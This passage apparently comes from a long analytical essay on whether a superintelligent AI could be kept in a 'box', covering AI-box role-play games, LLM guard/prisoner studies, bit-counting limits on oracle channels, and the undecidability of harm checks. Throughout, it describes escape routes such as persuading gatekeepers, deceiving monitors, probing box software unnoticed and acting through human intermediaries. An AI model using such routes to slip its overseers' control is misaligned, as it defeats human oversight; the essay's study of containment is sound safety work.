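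Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's reply and so is not neutral, examined Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting claim in mid-2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the most recent Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the top two places and an AI came third. He estimated that the best AI systems would rate about 31 against 36 for top professionals, and they were gaining about 0.9 points a month, a rate at which they would catch up in about six months. The results so far are consistent with both sides' views. Alexander admits he has found no decisive refutation of the prediction, and he expects results from the next two years to settle it. The prediction will look right if AI forecasters level off near the best humans.

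Two equally accurate forecasters can get different results. One founder told Alexander that his company's forecasting AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander credits this partly to speed and diligence, because an AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week. The AI could not repeat this because it had already taken most of the easy money.

An AI that is no better than the best people at any single judgment can still gain a great deal by making very many judgments, until it runs out of opportunities. A boxed AI with one gatekeeper would have few such opportunities in conversation, but it might have many more when looking for flaws in its box's software, if it could test its guesses unnoticed.

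### How much room there is above us

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks five assumptions about superhuman AI have no evidence behind them, including the assumption that intelligence can expand without limit. The argument from chimpanzees doesn't need that assumption, because a large but finite gap between AI and human intelligence would be enough.

Carlsmith gives physical reasons to expect at least some room for intelligence above the human level. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer can run about two billion cycles a second. Signals in the brain travel at a few hundred metres a second at most, and light travels about a million times faster. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. These figures make Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner more plausible, but they don't show whether a machine could understand things that people never could.

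Conitzer considers the possibility that an AI would know every subject about as well as a talented person could know one after a lifetime of study. People could then still follow its reasons, with a lot of effort and some help, and have a useful say in decisions. He doubts that the gap between AI and people would stay so small. People still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery, which he takes as a sign that some things lie near the limits of human understanding. If he is right, the people guarding an AI would sometimes have to approve or reject things that nobody could explain to them.

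### Whether one scale fits AI

The AI Futures Project responds to the objection that intelligence is hard to measure by citing a 2017 parody paper, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a long, thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. A jumbo jet is still clearly larger than a person, and the project thinks it is just as clear that Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew.

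The jet is easy to compare with a person because it is longer, taller, heavier and bulkier, so nobody has to decide how much each measure counts. The comparison with Mozart would fit an AI that was better than people at everything that matters, but the AI systems of 2026 are not.

AI has far surpassed people at chess, Go and predicting how proteins fold. In chess and Go, a program can play against itself and learn immediately who won. A political forecaster has to wait for the event and has a limited number of elections to learn from.

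Even within forecasting, AI's ability seems to vary by subject. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged the best people and the best AI systems too close to rank clearly. If he had to guess, he would give AI a slight edge in finance and people a slight edge on other subjects.

An AI from a company called Preseen came third in the Metaculus Cup and beat every human in a tournament about finance. Partway through the next Cup, it was in 40th place. Luck plays a large part in these contests, so the fall may not reflect its ability.

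*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. Current AI is much broader than a savant, but it doesn't beat people at everything. None of the comparisons with animals or children has a prisoner with such uneven abilities. An adult is better than a five-year-old at planning, lying, reading and picking locks, so the reader never has to ask which of these skills an escape would need.

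If an AI is much better at some skills than others, whether it can be contained could depend on whether escape requires several skills or just one. Suppose an AI has a 90 percent chance of finding a flaw in the software, a 50 percent chance of deceiving its monitors and a 10 percent chance of persuading the gatekeeper, and that these chances are independent. If it must do all three to escape, its chance is 4.5 percent. If any one is enough, the same AI's chance is 95.5 percent. Making escape depend on several different skills therefore helps more against an uneven AI than against one that is good at everything.

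Conitzer describes an AI that outdoes people in speed, scale or engineering but understands the world less well in some ways. He finds this more realistic than an AI with a small lead at everything. He also imagines an AI that is not superintelligent but can build a superintelligent successor. Neither AI is much like an adult among kindergartners, and each would need a different kind of containment.

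### What the dodo could not have known

Another commenter on *The AI-box for hunter-gatherers* compares people who feel no fear of AI to the dodo, which had no fear of humans when it first met them. Of these comparisons, this one best fits the diagnosis, because it is about misjudging a stranger rather than about power. Nothing in the dodo's experience had prepared it for sailors, so it would have been calm whether or not they were dangerous, and its calm was no evidence that they were harmless.

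The comparisons with animals and children show that a prisoner could use means that its guards can't foresee, or even understand afterwards. This is a good reply to someone who trusts a box because he can't imagine how anything would get out. But it doesn't show that escape is likely, and Tegmark himself calls such arguments from human dominance "frustratingly vague and unspecified". Estimating the likelihood would require knowing how far a particular AI exceeds its guards, and whether it exceeds them in the abilities needed to escape their box. The stories about mice and kindergartners can't be used to estimate either, because the writers who invented them chose the size and kind of gap.

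## What the AI-box role-play games tested and found

In an AI-box game, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper. Their play determines who wins, whereas the writer decides the winner in a story about kindergartners guarding an adult. The game's result is therefore some evidence about AI containment, although both players are human and most have kept their conversations secret.

### The 2002 protocol

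In *AI-Box Experiments*, a July 2002 message to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) reported that he had played the AI in two games, and he linked to a suggested protocol for further games. The players in his own games had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. He had followed the protocol's restrictions on the AI player anyway, and he wished he had thought of its restrictions on the gatekeeper in time to use them.

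Under Yudkowsky's protocol, two people talk by text for at least two hours. The game can continue after that for as long as the AI player can keep the gatekeeper talking. Yudkowsky told the list that the second game took about four hours. A single gatekeeper has both the right and the power to release the AI. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper ($10 in the first game and $20 in the second).

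The AI player may lie and manipulate but can't offer money or make threats outside the game. The gatekeeper loses only by deliberately releasing the AI, so typing the words of release by mistake doesn't count. Neither does accepting a blueprint for a dangerous machine or giving the AI limited Internet access, even if a real AI could obviously use these to escape.

The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including being illogical, refusing outright or dropping out of character, but he has to keep talking. He can't consult friends or a committee, and he can't threaten to destroy the AI as soon as it argues for its freedom. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The AI player also dictates the results of any test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here's a cure" and both treat it as real, though the gatekeeper may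 still answer that he doesn't care.

Yudkowsky wrote the AI player's restrictions to fit his own claim, that a transhuman AI could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He wrote the gatekeeper's to fit the belief he was disputing, which he worded as "I can't imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade me". A game between two people can't test his claim, because neither of them is a transhuman AI. But it can test the conclusion people draw from the belief he disputed, that nothing would persuade them. A gatekeeper who loses was wrong to conclude this, even if he really couldn't imagine what would persuade him.

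Michael Wiik, a member of the list, called the protocol ridiculous and asked what it would prove, since the AI player could lie about anything, including having agreed to the rules. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules and has to announce a release himself. An AI player therefore can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. Yudkowsky wrote that the purpose was to show that people who couldn't imagine being persuaded were wrong. At the time he would play only against people who held that belief and actually proposed to box a transhuman AI. He didn't mean the game to be fair, because if one side had no chance of winning, that would answer the question.

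### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky won the first game against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and the second against David McFadzean that July. McFadzean knew that Russell had released the AI, but he said this wasn't proof and remained convinced that nothing could make him do the same.

People then began to offer much larger stakes, and Yudkowsky recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible* that some offered him $5,000 if he could persuade them. He thought they were just curious, since they didn't seem sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI would fail. The money tempted him, so he checked that they could afford to lose it and played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

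Yudkowsky therefore won the first three games and lost the last two. He won both games with small stakes but only one of the three with large stakes. One explanation is that people resist harder when a release would cost them thousands of dollars. But if the stakes made no difference and his three wins fell at random among the five games, he would still have had a three in ten chance of winning both small-stakes games. The later gatekeepers also held different beliefs from the first two, so we can't tell from these five games whether the money mattered.

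They can't show much about his skill either. Suppose he had the same chance p of winning every game. The chance of winning at least three out of five would be

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Yudkowsky won three of his five games as the AI, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for his success rate of about 15 to 95 percent. If his true rate were about 15 percent, he would have had a 2.5 percent chance of winning three or more games. If it were about 95 percent, he would have had a 2.5 percent chance of winning three or fewer. The interval assumes that his opponents were a random sample of possible gatekeepers, but he chose the first two for their beliefs and the others for the money they offered. Estimating the rate to within ten points either way would take about a hundred games.

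Yudkowsky warns on his page about the protocol that the results are "strictly anecdotal evidence", although he sometimes calls the AI box an experiment.

### Later games

Justin Corwin ran the largest series, with 26 games. According to Bloom and Multicore, he approached the gatekeepers himself, set no time limit, and won many of the games but not all. They don't give the number of wins, which would have allowed a more precise estimate of the win rate than five games could. Twenty wins, for example, would give an interval from about 56 to 91 percent.

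Tuxedage, a user of the forum LessWrong, played the AI four times in 2013. After losing the first game, he banned gatekeepers from typing "k" after every message without reading it and from browsing other websites during the game, both of which Yudkowsky's protocol had allowed. Under the new rules he beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, as he reports in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. (The other win in the title was an earlier game, which he played as gatekeeper.) He gave the next two games to the highest bidders and lost both, as he describes in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. Each of these gatekeepers paid $300 to play and had agreed to $750 if the AI got out.

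One gatekeeper, Alexei, worried that the AI player could invent a backstory in which releasing the AI was the right thing to do, such as one where its builders had been extremely careful about safety. So the players agreed that the gatekeeper would decide the facts of the simulated world. Alexei kept the AI in, but he believes he would have lost under the usual rules. The other gatekeeper, who has stayed anonymous, held out for five hours.

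In 2015 a player called pinkgothic won a game under Tuxedage's rules and, with the gatekeeper's consent, published the conversation. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes the logs, except for a missing section that the two players reconstructed from memory.

In a more recent game, a software engineer who writes as Datawitch played the Gatekeeper and released the AI, played by a housemate, Ra, after about four hours. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* lists a few departures from the protocol, including that the players had no money at stake and didn't announce the game publicly in advance. Datawitch doesn't think these made a difference.

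*I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that the AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes to a gatekeeper who behaved like a slow bureaucracy. By then, the AI had obtained the medical databases of 500 hospitals and constant video from people's phones, and the gatekeeper had released nanobots that the AI had designed into the atmosphere. None of this counted as an escape under Yudkowsky's rules. In a real laboratory, releasing those nanobots would hardly count as successful containment, so a gatekeeper's win doesn't always mean that the AI would have been contained in practice.

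| AI player | Result for the AI | Changes to the rules | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 3 wins, 2 losses | Only secrecy and the time limit agreed in the first two; large stakes in the last three | Results public, conversations secret |
| Justin Corwin | Many wins in 26 games, exact number not given | No time limit; he approached the gatekeepers | A brief summary by other people |
| Tuxedage | 1 win, 3 losses | After the first loss, gatekeepers had to read and consider every message; Alexei also controlled the simulated facts | Both players' accounts; outsiders read the logs of two games |
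| pinkgothic | 1 win | Tuxedage's rules | Logs published, with one part reconstructed |
| Ra | 1 win | No money and no public announcement in advance | The gatekeeper's account |
| Writer of *I played as AI in AI box* | 1 loss | None mentioned | The AI player's account; gatekeeper anonymous |

Excluding Corwin's series, the AI players in the table won six of twelve games. That is a poor estimate of how often AI players win in general, because people are more likely to write about a surprising result. A commenter on Datawitch's post suspected that gatekeepers who win "predictably" don't bother to report it, and mentioned having won that way. In 2013 Tuxedage wrote that many people had played, but that he knew of hardly anyone besides Yudkowsky and himself who had won as the AI. He thought gatekeepers should win by default.

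Suppose AI players really win 5 percent of their games, and people report every win but only one loss in ten. Out of 200 games, the public would hear about 10 wins and 19 losses, which looks like a success rate of 34 percent.

A commenter on Datawitch's post offered to bet $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000 that they could resist letting the AI out, and predicted that nobody would accept. An AI player with a better than one-in-eleven chance of winning would make money on average by taking the bet. But if nobody accepted, that would be weak evidence that AI players can't win, because good ones seem to hate the game. After his two losses, Tuxedage asked for $3,000 to play again, plus another $3,000 if he won, and hoped nobody would pay it.

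### What the gatekeepers expected

Before playing, several gatekeepers wrote down how likely they thought they were to release the human player and how likely they were to release a real boxed AI. Their answers are evidence about whether people confuse the two.

| Gatekeeper | Chance of releasing a human player | Chance of releasing a real AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexei | 2% | 99% | Kept the AI in |
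| Tuxedage's anonymous opponent | Under 1% | 50% | Kept the AI in |
| pinkgothic's opponent | 0% | 25% | Released the AI |
| Writer of *AI Box Role Plays* | Under 1% | Under 1% | The only challenger never appeared |

Alexei was nearly certain that he would beat a person and lose to an AI, so he hadn't mistaken the AI for a clever human. Two of the others also expected an AI to be far more persuasive than their human opponent. Only *AI Box Role Plays* gave both about the same chance, as we would expect from anchoring on human adversaries. But its stated reason was that words are "a weak medium for a committed individual", which is a belief about resolve and doesn't depend on who is speaking.

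Four people are too few to refute the diagnosis, and all four were already interested enough in AI risk to discuss these games online. Someone hearing about boxing for the first time might well answer differently. Anyone running a larger series could ask both questions with very little extra effort.

The gatekeeper who gave pinkgothic no chance made a different mistake. He thought a real AI might persuade him but was sure that a person couldn't, and a person did. He had overestimated his own resistance to persuasion, as people commonly do. AI players can be overconfident too. Tuxedage put his chances at 90 percent against Alexei, before they changed the rules, and at 85 percent against the anonymous gatekeeper. If both figures had been right, he would have had only a 1.5 percent chance of losing both games.

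### Language models as prisoners

Researchers have given language models similar roles, but no published study seems to have set a model against a determined human gatekeeper under the 2002 rules. In the closest study, *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues had one copy of a model play a prison guard and another play a prisoner who wanted either to escape or to get an extra hour in the yard. The guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine. The researchers tested five models but analyzed only three, because the other two repeatedly mixed up the two roles.

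The guard granted the escape in about 3 percent of conversations with Llama 3, 5 percent with Command-r and 6.5 percent with Orca 2. It granted the extra yard time much more often, in 65, 50.5 and 23 percent of conversations respectively. The escape figures are low partly because some prisoners never tried to persuade the guard. Llama 3's prisoner made no attempt in 91 percent of the escape conversations. If every escape followed an attempt, Llama 3's prisoner succeeded in more than a third of the conversations where it tried, Command-r's in about 16 percent and Orca 2's in about 12 percent.

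These models are now more than two years old, and the guards were also models, whose only reason to fear an escape came from their instructions. The results are weak evidence of how a human guard would do. They do show that a count of escapes is hard to interpret without a count of attempts, because a guard hasn't been tested if the boxed AI never asks to leave.

A newer benchmark, from *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), includes a scenario in which a sandboxed AI asks its safety operator for unrestricted Internet access. *LLM Wardens* reports only a combined success rate for all 14 scenarios, in which models playing the persuader won 34.7 percent of the time against other models.

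### The case for secrecy and the case against it

When Yudkowsky was asked in July 2002 whether he would release the conversations, he said he would rather not have readers conclude that they "wouldn't have been convinced by that". He argued that readers who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper will find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them.

The response to pinkgothic's logs suggests that he was partly right. Publishing them let some readers feel superior to the gatekeeper, but it also persuaded people who had doubts because of the secrecy. One reader commented that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did if they were worried about an unfriendly AI, but still found the logs very convincing evidence that somebody would release a boxed AI. Another reader, who didn't believe in the secret wins, accepted that this one seemed real.

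Privacy also affects how people play. Datawitch said things to Ra that Datawitch wouldn't want on a public forum, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently without the promise of secrecy. A gatekeeper who expected an audience would have a strong extra reason to hold out, to avoid being known to strangers as the person who let the AI out.

A reader who sees only the result can't tell why the gatekeeper gave in. The AI player might have secretly offered a bribe. The gatekeeper might have wanted to help publicize the danger of AI, or might have given in to something that only a friend or housemate could have said. Yudkowsky's two losses are some evidence against collusion, since someone faking results would probably not have invented losses. They aren't evidence against the other explanations, under which both players could be honest and the result would still be weak evidence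 about a real AI.

Secrecy also keeps gatekeepers from learning from earlier games. Tuxedage's anonymous opponent thinks there's a large chance he would have given in if he hadn't read Tuxedage's earlier posts. Tuxedage agreed that he lost because of the hints in them, although he had described only his general approach. This suggests that gatekeepers can prepare for particular methods of persuasion, and pinkgothic published partly to help people develop what the post calls "antibodies". Yudkowsky was answering people who thought they needed no training, but a collection of lost games would help show whether trained staff could guard a box.

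A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested a compromise in which someone both players trust reads the logs and answers a few specific questions, such as whether the AI player offered a real-world bribe. Tuxedage's games came close to this. Alexei read the log of the anonymous gatekeeper's game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules and the spirit of the experiment, and someone else confirmed that the players in the SoundLogic game had followed the rules. Neither reader reported why the gatekeeper held out or gave in, which is what an outsider would most want to know.

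### What a win or a loss shows

A single game in which a gatekeeper releases a human player is enough to show that the gatekeeper can be persuaded, whatever the general success rate of people playing the AI. That gatekeeper would probably do no better against an AI that could do everything the person did.

However, an AI may not be able to do everything the person did. Ra knew Datawitch well because they lived together. Datawitch replies that an AI could learn as much from private chat logs. That is true if the AI can read them, but a strict box would prevent that.

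A gatekeeper's win shows much less, because a weak opponent's failure is little evidence that a strong one would fail. AI may already be a stronger opponent than most of these players. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI persuades people in text better than expert humans do.

A developer could still use the games to choose staff, by having candidates play many times and hiring only those who never give in. This would exclude anyone whom ordinary people can persuade. It would also tend to select people who refuse no matter what they hear, so somebody else would have to decide when to open the box.

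The games provide little support for the diagnosis that overconfidence in containment comes from picturing a human-level adversary. When a human player gets out, people who trusted the box because they pictured a human prisoner were too confident even about the human, so they would have been wrong even if the AI had been no more capable than they imagined. The games are also a problem for people who want to plan against a roughly human-level AI, because a lone gatekeeper with the power to release it may not be able to contain even that AI.

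These results don't imply that every form of containment would fail. One of the gatekeepers who released Yudkowsky still advocates boxing where it makes sense, and the two are consistent. Similarly, a bank that discovers one of its managers would hand over the keys can require two managers to open the vault.

### From a game to a real box

Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, admired the first two results but questioned how committed the gatekeepers had been. They had said they were firm, but he wondered what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested letting other people question a gatekeeper in public before the game and offer him reasons to keep the AI in. Finney thought a release would be more impressive if readers had first seen how determined the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it next time.

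Finney's doubt applies to all the games, because a gatekeeper who gives in loses only a little money and some pride, and nothing dangerous gets out. He may concede because he has enjoyed the argument or wants to see what happens. The protocol bars the AI player from offering real-world reasons to release the AI, but the gatekeeper can still think of some himself.

A skeptic in *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* doubts that Yudkowsky, if imprisoned, could talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours. Guards rarely release prisoners on request, even when the prisoner is more intelligent than the guard, so the skeptic finds the game results suspect.

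A parole board is a closer comparison than a prison guard, because guards have no right to release anyone. Yudkowsky's protocol gives the gatekeeper that right, and any boxing plan that could end in release needs someone to have it. A parole board hears prisoners argue for their freedom and releases some of them, occasionally by mistake. Unlike a gatekeeper in the game, though, it usually has several members, has records that the prisoner didn't write, and can put off its decision.

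The protocol removes all of these safeguards, and in that respect it makes escape easier than from a well-run box. Yudkowsky listed some variations that would restore them, including one in which the AI would have to persuade all or most of a committee. If three people each had an independent 10 percent chance of giving in, the AI would persuade all three only once in a thousand attempts. The chances would probably not be independent, because an argument that worked on one member might work on the rest. Even so, a rough measurement would be more useful to a designer than another game with one gatekeeper.

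In other respects, the game makes escape harder. The AI player has no real cure for cancer to offer, can't win by trickery, and has very little time. Datawitch found four hours exhausting and pointed out that guarding a real AI would be a full-time job. Somebody who talked to it eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would play the equivalent of a thousand two-hour games. If each game carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of release, the AI would have a 63 percent chance of getting out within a year. A really immovable gatekeeper would do much better, because someone who has refused a thousand times is more likely to refuse again.

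SoundLogic's game suggests a simple protection, which is to require the gatekeeper to confirm a release a week later, after time away from the AI. SoundLogic decided to release the AI, and in the game that decision was final. Asked about it afterwards, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought they no longer stood by the decision, and described having gone through a "phase" of wanting to let the AI out. If a real laboratory required the later confirmation, that phase might well have passed by then. The 2002 protocol can't test this because it allows the AI player to skip the week.

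## Whether a box can be judged without imagining the AI's moves

Someone who doesn't trust their own picture of a superintelligence could try to judge a box by limits that hold whatever is inside it. For example, if the owner of a combination lock picked a six-digit code at random and kept it secret, anyone with one guess has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, however intelligent they are. Writers on AI boxes have looked for similar certainty by counting the messages an AI could send, by asking what a system that leaked nothing would be good for, and by applying a theorem about what computers can't work out.

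### Counting the messages

A "yes" or "no" answer carries at most one bit of information. Twenty such answers can form 2^20 = 1,048,576 sequences, so even the most intelligent AI could choose among only about a million messages. Someone who read one sequence per second for eight hours a day would finish them all in 37 days. A page of 3,000 letters and spaces can carry about 14,000 bits, and the number of possible pages has more than 4,000 digits. Ordinary English carries far less because much of it is predictable, but a limit meant to hold for any AI can't assume that the AI will write ordinary English.

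The count covers only the channels the builder has included. If the AI can also stay silent, each turn has three possible outcomes, and twenty turns give about 3.5 billion messages instead of a million. In computer security, the problem of stopping a program from leaking information goes back to Butler Lampson's "confinement problem" of 1973, as Chalmers notes in *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his 2010 paper about superintelligence.

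The number of bits in a message also does not measure how much harm it can do. If a general has promised to attack when the machine answers "yes", one bit is enough to start a war.

A small count still gives a real guarantee when it is combined with evidence about how people react. Suppose a laboratory secretly replaces the AI's answers with coin tosses and records how often the gatekeeper releases it. If a session contains n yes-or-no answers, then

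chance of release with the AI ≤ 2^n × chance of release with coins

Coin flips will produce any given sequence of n answers, including the one the AI would have chosen, once in every 2^n sessions on average, so the AI's chance of release is at most 2^n times the chance with coins. If 3,000 coin sessions pass without a release, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident that the chance with coins is below about one in a thousand. With five answers in a session, an AI of any ability would then have at most a 3.2 percent chance of being released. With ten answers, the limit is above 100 percent and guarantees nothing. With twenty, the laboratory would need about three billion coin sessions without a release to bring the limit down to 0.1 percent.

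People can judge a very narrow channel by studying only the gatekeeper, without imagining what the AI might say. But this method works only if the AI can send no more than a few bits in total across all its sessions.

### Two designs for an oracle

An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that their oracle is arbitrarily superintelligent rather than human-level, wants to escape, and could do so if it were free to say anything. They reason that a design safe in the hardest case will also be safe in easier ones.

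Their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that its builders consider safe. To let it answer more general questions, the builders could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. But to make that estimate, they would again have to judge how capable the AI is, because a more persuasive writer may need fewer words.

Safe answers can also become dangerous in combination. Suppose the builders trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. If they ask two oracles for five bits each, the two halves could form a ten-bit message that nobody has judged safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can verify the first half and finish rewarding the first oracle before they ask the second. A single oracle could spread a message over several answers in the same way,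 so they also require the oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer. This is an assumption about the oracle's aims, and counting bits can't confirm it.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can write answers of any length. Usually the oracle shuts down without a reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. An oracle that maximizes only this reward gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it is never rewarded for an answer that somebody reads.

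Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Its errors fell to zero when nobody read its predictions, but not when people did, because publishing the predictions changed the profits. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the network publicly predicted 6. The design therefore works best for questions whose answers don't change when people hear them. It also needs a scoring machine that the oracle can't tamper with, which is harder to guarantee for a more capable oracle.

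### When the useful answer is long

In the forum thread *AI box question*, a poster who believes that a superintelligence "could do anything to a human" through text asks what harm it could do if it could reply only "Yes", "No", "Maybe" and the like. This poster isn't anchoring on a human-level adversary, because they have imagined an extremely powerful one and trust the box anyway. One respondent accepts that such a box might be safe in theory but can't see how anyone would get enough use out of it, and adds that developers need much more than a few short outputs to build and debug such a system.

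In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares write that burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete would make an AI "safe but useless". They argue that people want a superintelligence because it could invent things they can't, and that a request for a new technology is "an incredibly rich channel of influence all on its own". They imagine an AI that can talk only to a woman called Alice. To build what it has designed, Alice has to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can act in the world through her without persuading her to release it.

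A protein made of 300 amino acids, each of one of twenty kinds, takes about 1,300 bits to specify, so a medical researcher who asks for a new one needs an answer far too large for the narrow channel. But if the researcher asks which of 1,000 candidate drugs is the most promising, the answer takes only ten bits. If each drug would need a year of trials, the answer could save centuries of work. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest something similar for research funding. People would fund the project the oracle picks and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

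There are therefore useful systems between the concrete bunker and Alice, though they mostly choose among options that people have already thought of. Mathematics is another exception, because an AI could write a proof of any length and send it to a simple checking program that outputs only whether the proof is valid. If it is valid, people would learn that the theorem is true without reading anything the AI wrote. Nobody has a comparable program for checking that a machine or a medicine does what its inventor claims and nothing else.

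Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to studying a machine built by aliens who have good reason to trick you. This part of their reply depends on the capability gap. Any useful AI must have a channel through which it affects the world, but people lose their safety by using the AI only if it can deceive whoever checks its work. A pocket calculator's output also affects the world, and nobody worries that something is hidden in its answer.

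### A system nobody can observe

A similar trade-off follows from a point Chalmers made in 2010 about an AI that people would study inside a simulated world before giving it access to ours. Anything the observers see is information that has leaked out and may affect what they do, so nobody could observe a perfectly leakproof world, which would make it pointless.

This is true of every program, including one that plays noughts and crosses. It shows that a useful box must leak something, but it gives no reason to think the leak is dangerous. Chalmers also concluded that a system far beyond human intelligence would almost certainly escape if it wanted to, but this required a further premise about the system's ability, that it could work out what would make people release it. He thought the same precautions could reasonably be expected to work for a time on earlier, less capable systems.

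He also wanted to keep information about people from leaking in. No AI, however intelligent, can work out a fact that has left no trace in anything it receives. A randomly chosen code is therefore safe as long as nobody lets the AI see it or guess repeatedly. But an AI can learn about human nature from the human writing developers train it on.

People watch the AI to decide whether to release it. Yampolskiy has argued that nobody should ever release it. Chalmers isn't sure, because somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually and it would be better if the first one were benign. If Chalmers is right, people will have to judge the AI by what it lets them see, which gets harder as the AI gets better at deception.

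### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether a program could check an AI's actions before allowing them. Their "harming problem" is to determine, for any program R and any input D, whether running R on D would harm people. A solution would be a single procedure that always finishes and gives the right answer.

They prove that no such procedure exists by connecting it to the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. The argument runs as follows:

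1. Suppose that somebody has a procedure, Harm, that solves the harming problem.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then does something that certainly harms people.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops. It is therefore harmful if T stops on I, and harmless if T runs forever.
4. Ask Harm about the new program, without running it. The answer reveals whether T stops.
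5. Since this would work for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, states that there is no such number. To decide whether the new program is harmless, Harm would have to settle the conjecture.

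Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if people can stop it whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can, and conclude that no single algorithm can contain it in this sense.

### Weak programs and human prisoners

The theorem doesn't support the diagnosis, because its proof doesn't depend on intelligence. The program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is a few lines long and has almost no intelligence. If the theorem showed that a superintelligence would get out of its box, it would show the same about a lot of ordinary software.

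The theorem would even apply to the human prisoner whom people supposedly picture. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that "a man provided with paper, pencil, and rubber", and under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine, able to carry out any computation. No warden has an algorithm that predicts everything such a man might do, but prisons still hold people because walls work without predictions. In the earlier notation, the theorem gives no reason for h to be lower for a superintelligence than for a human.

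Chalmers made a related point against a critic who had argued from computability that machines could never far surpass people. He said that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so the class reveals little about intelligence. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) also argues from computability, using the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to claim that any "sufficiently expressive" AI will behave unpredictably. Expressiveness here concerns which computations a system can carry out, and quite simple programs can be sufficiently expressive.

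The proof also rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A laboratory could use one that approves a program when it can prove it safe and rejects everything else, including many harmless programs. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release about the theorem, co-author Iyad Rahwan objects that people wouldn't know whether the checker had finished or was still analyzing the threat. The laboratory could set a deadline and reject any program not approved by then. The theorem doesn't establish how many useful programs would be lost this way, and for a superintelligence it might be nearly all of them.

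### Checking one program at a time

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* that people routinely predict some of what a specific piece of code will do, although no procedure could do so for all code. Programmers can also write code to be easier to verify, and in principle they could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

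Alfonseca and colleagues accept much of this. They note that engineers have formally verified restricted programs for uses such as train scheduling, and that approximate checks with a small error rate remain possible. But they think a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the whole world, which would put it beyond these methods. The worry is reasonable for a very general AI, but it comes from their view of what people will want the AI to do, rather than from the theorem.

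They compare the task with finding "busy beavers", the simple machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can find them for every size. The five-state record holder runs for 47,176,870 steps, and when they wrote, about forty other machines of that size remained unresolved. In 2024, after a great deal of work, an online collaboration proved that the record holder was the busy beaver for its size.

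In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose that developers build AI from parts already proved to have the desired property, and make sure that it always stops. A checker can then test a system that takes L-bit inputs on all 2^L of them. That is about a million inputs for 20 bits, but a number with more than 2,400 digits for a 1,000-character prompt at eight bits per character. A more practical method is to filter each output through a "judge" program that replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The filter works however clever the AI is, provided the judge is right about what is acceptable. Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They also warn that if the AI runs in a loop, as an agent does, a judge that checks one output at a time may no longer guarantee anything about the AI's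 overall behavior.

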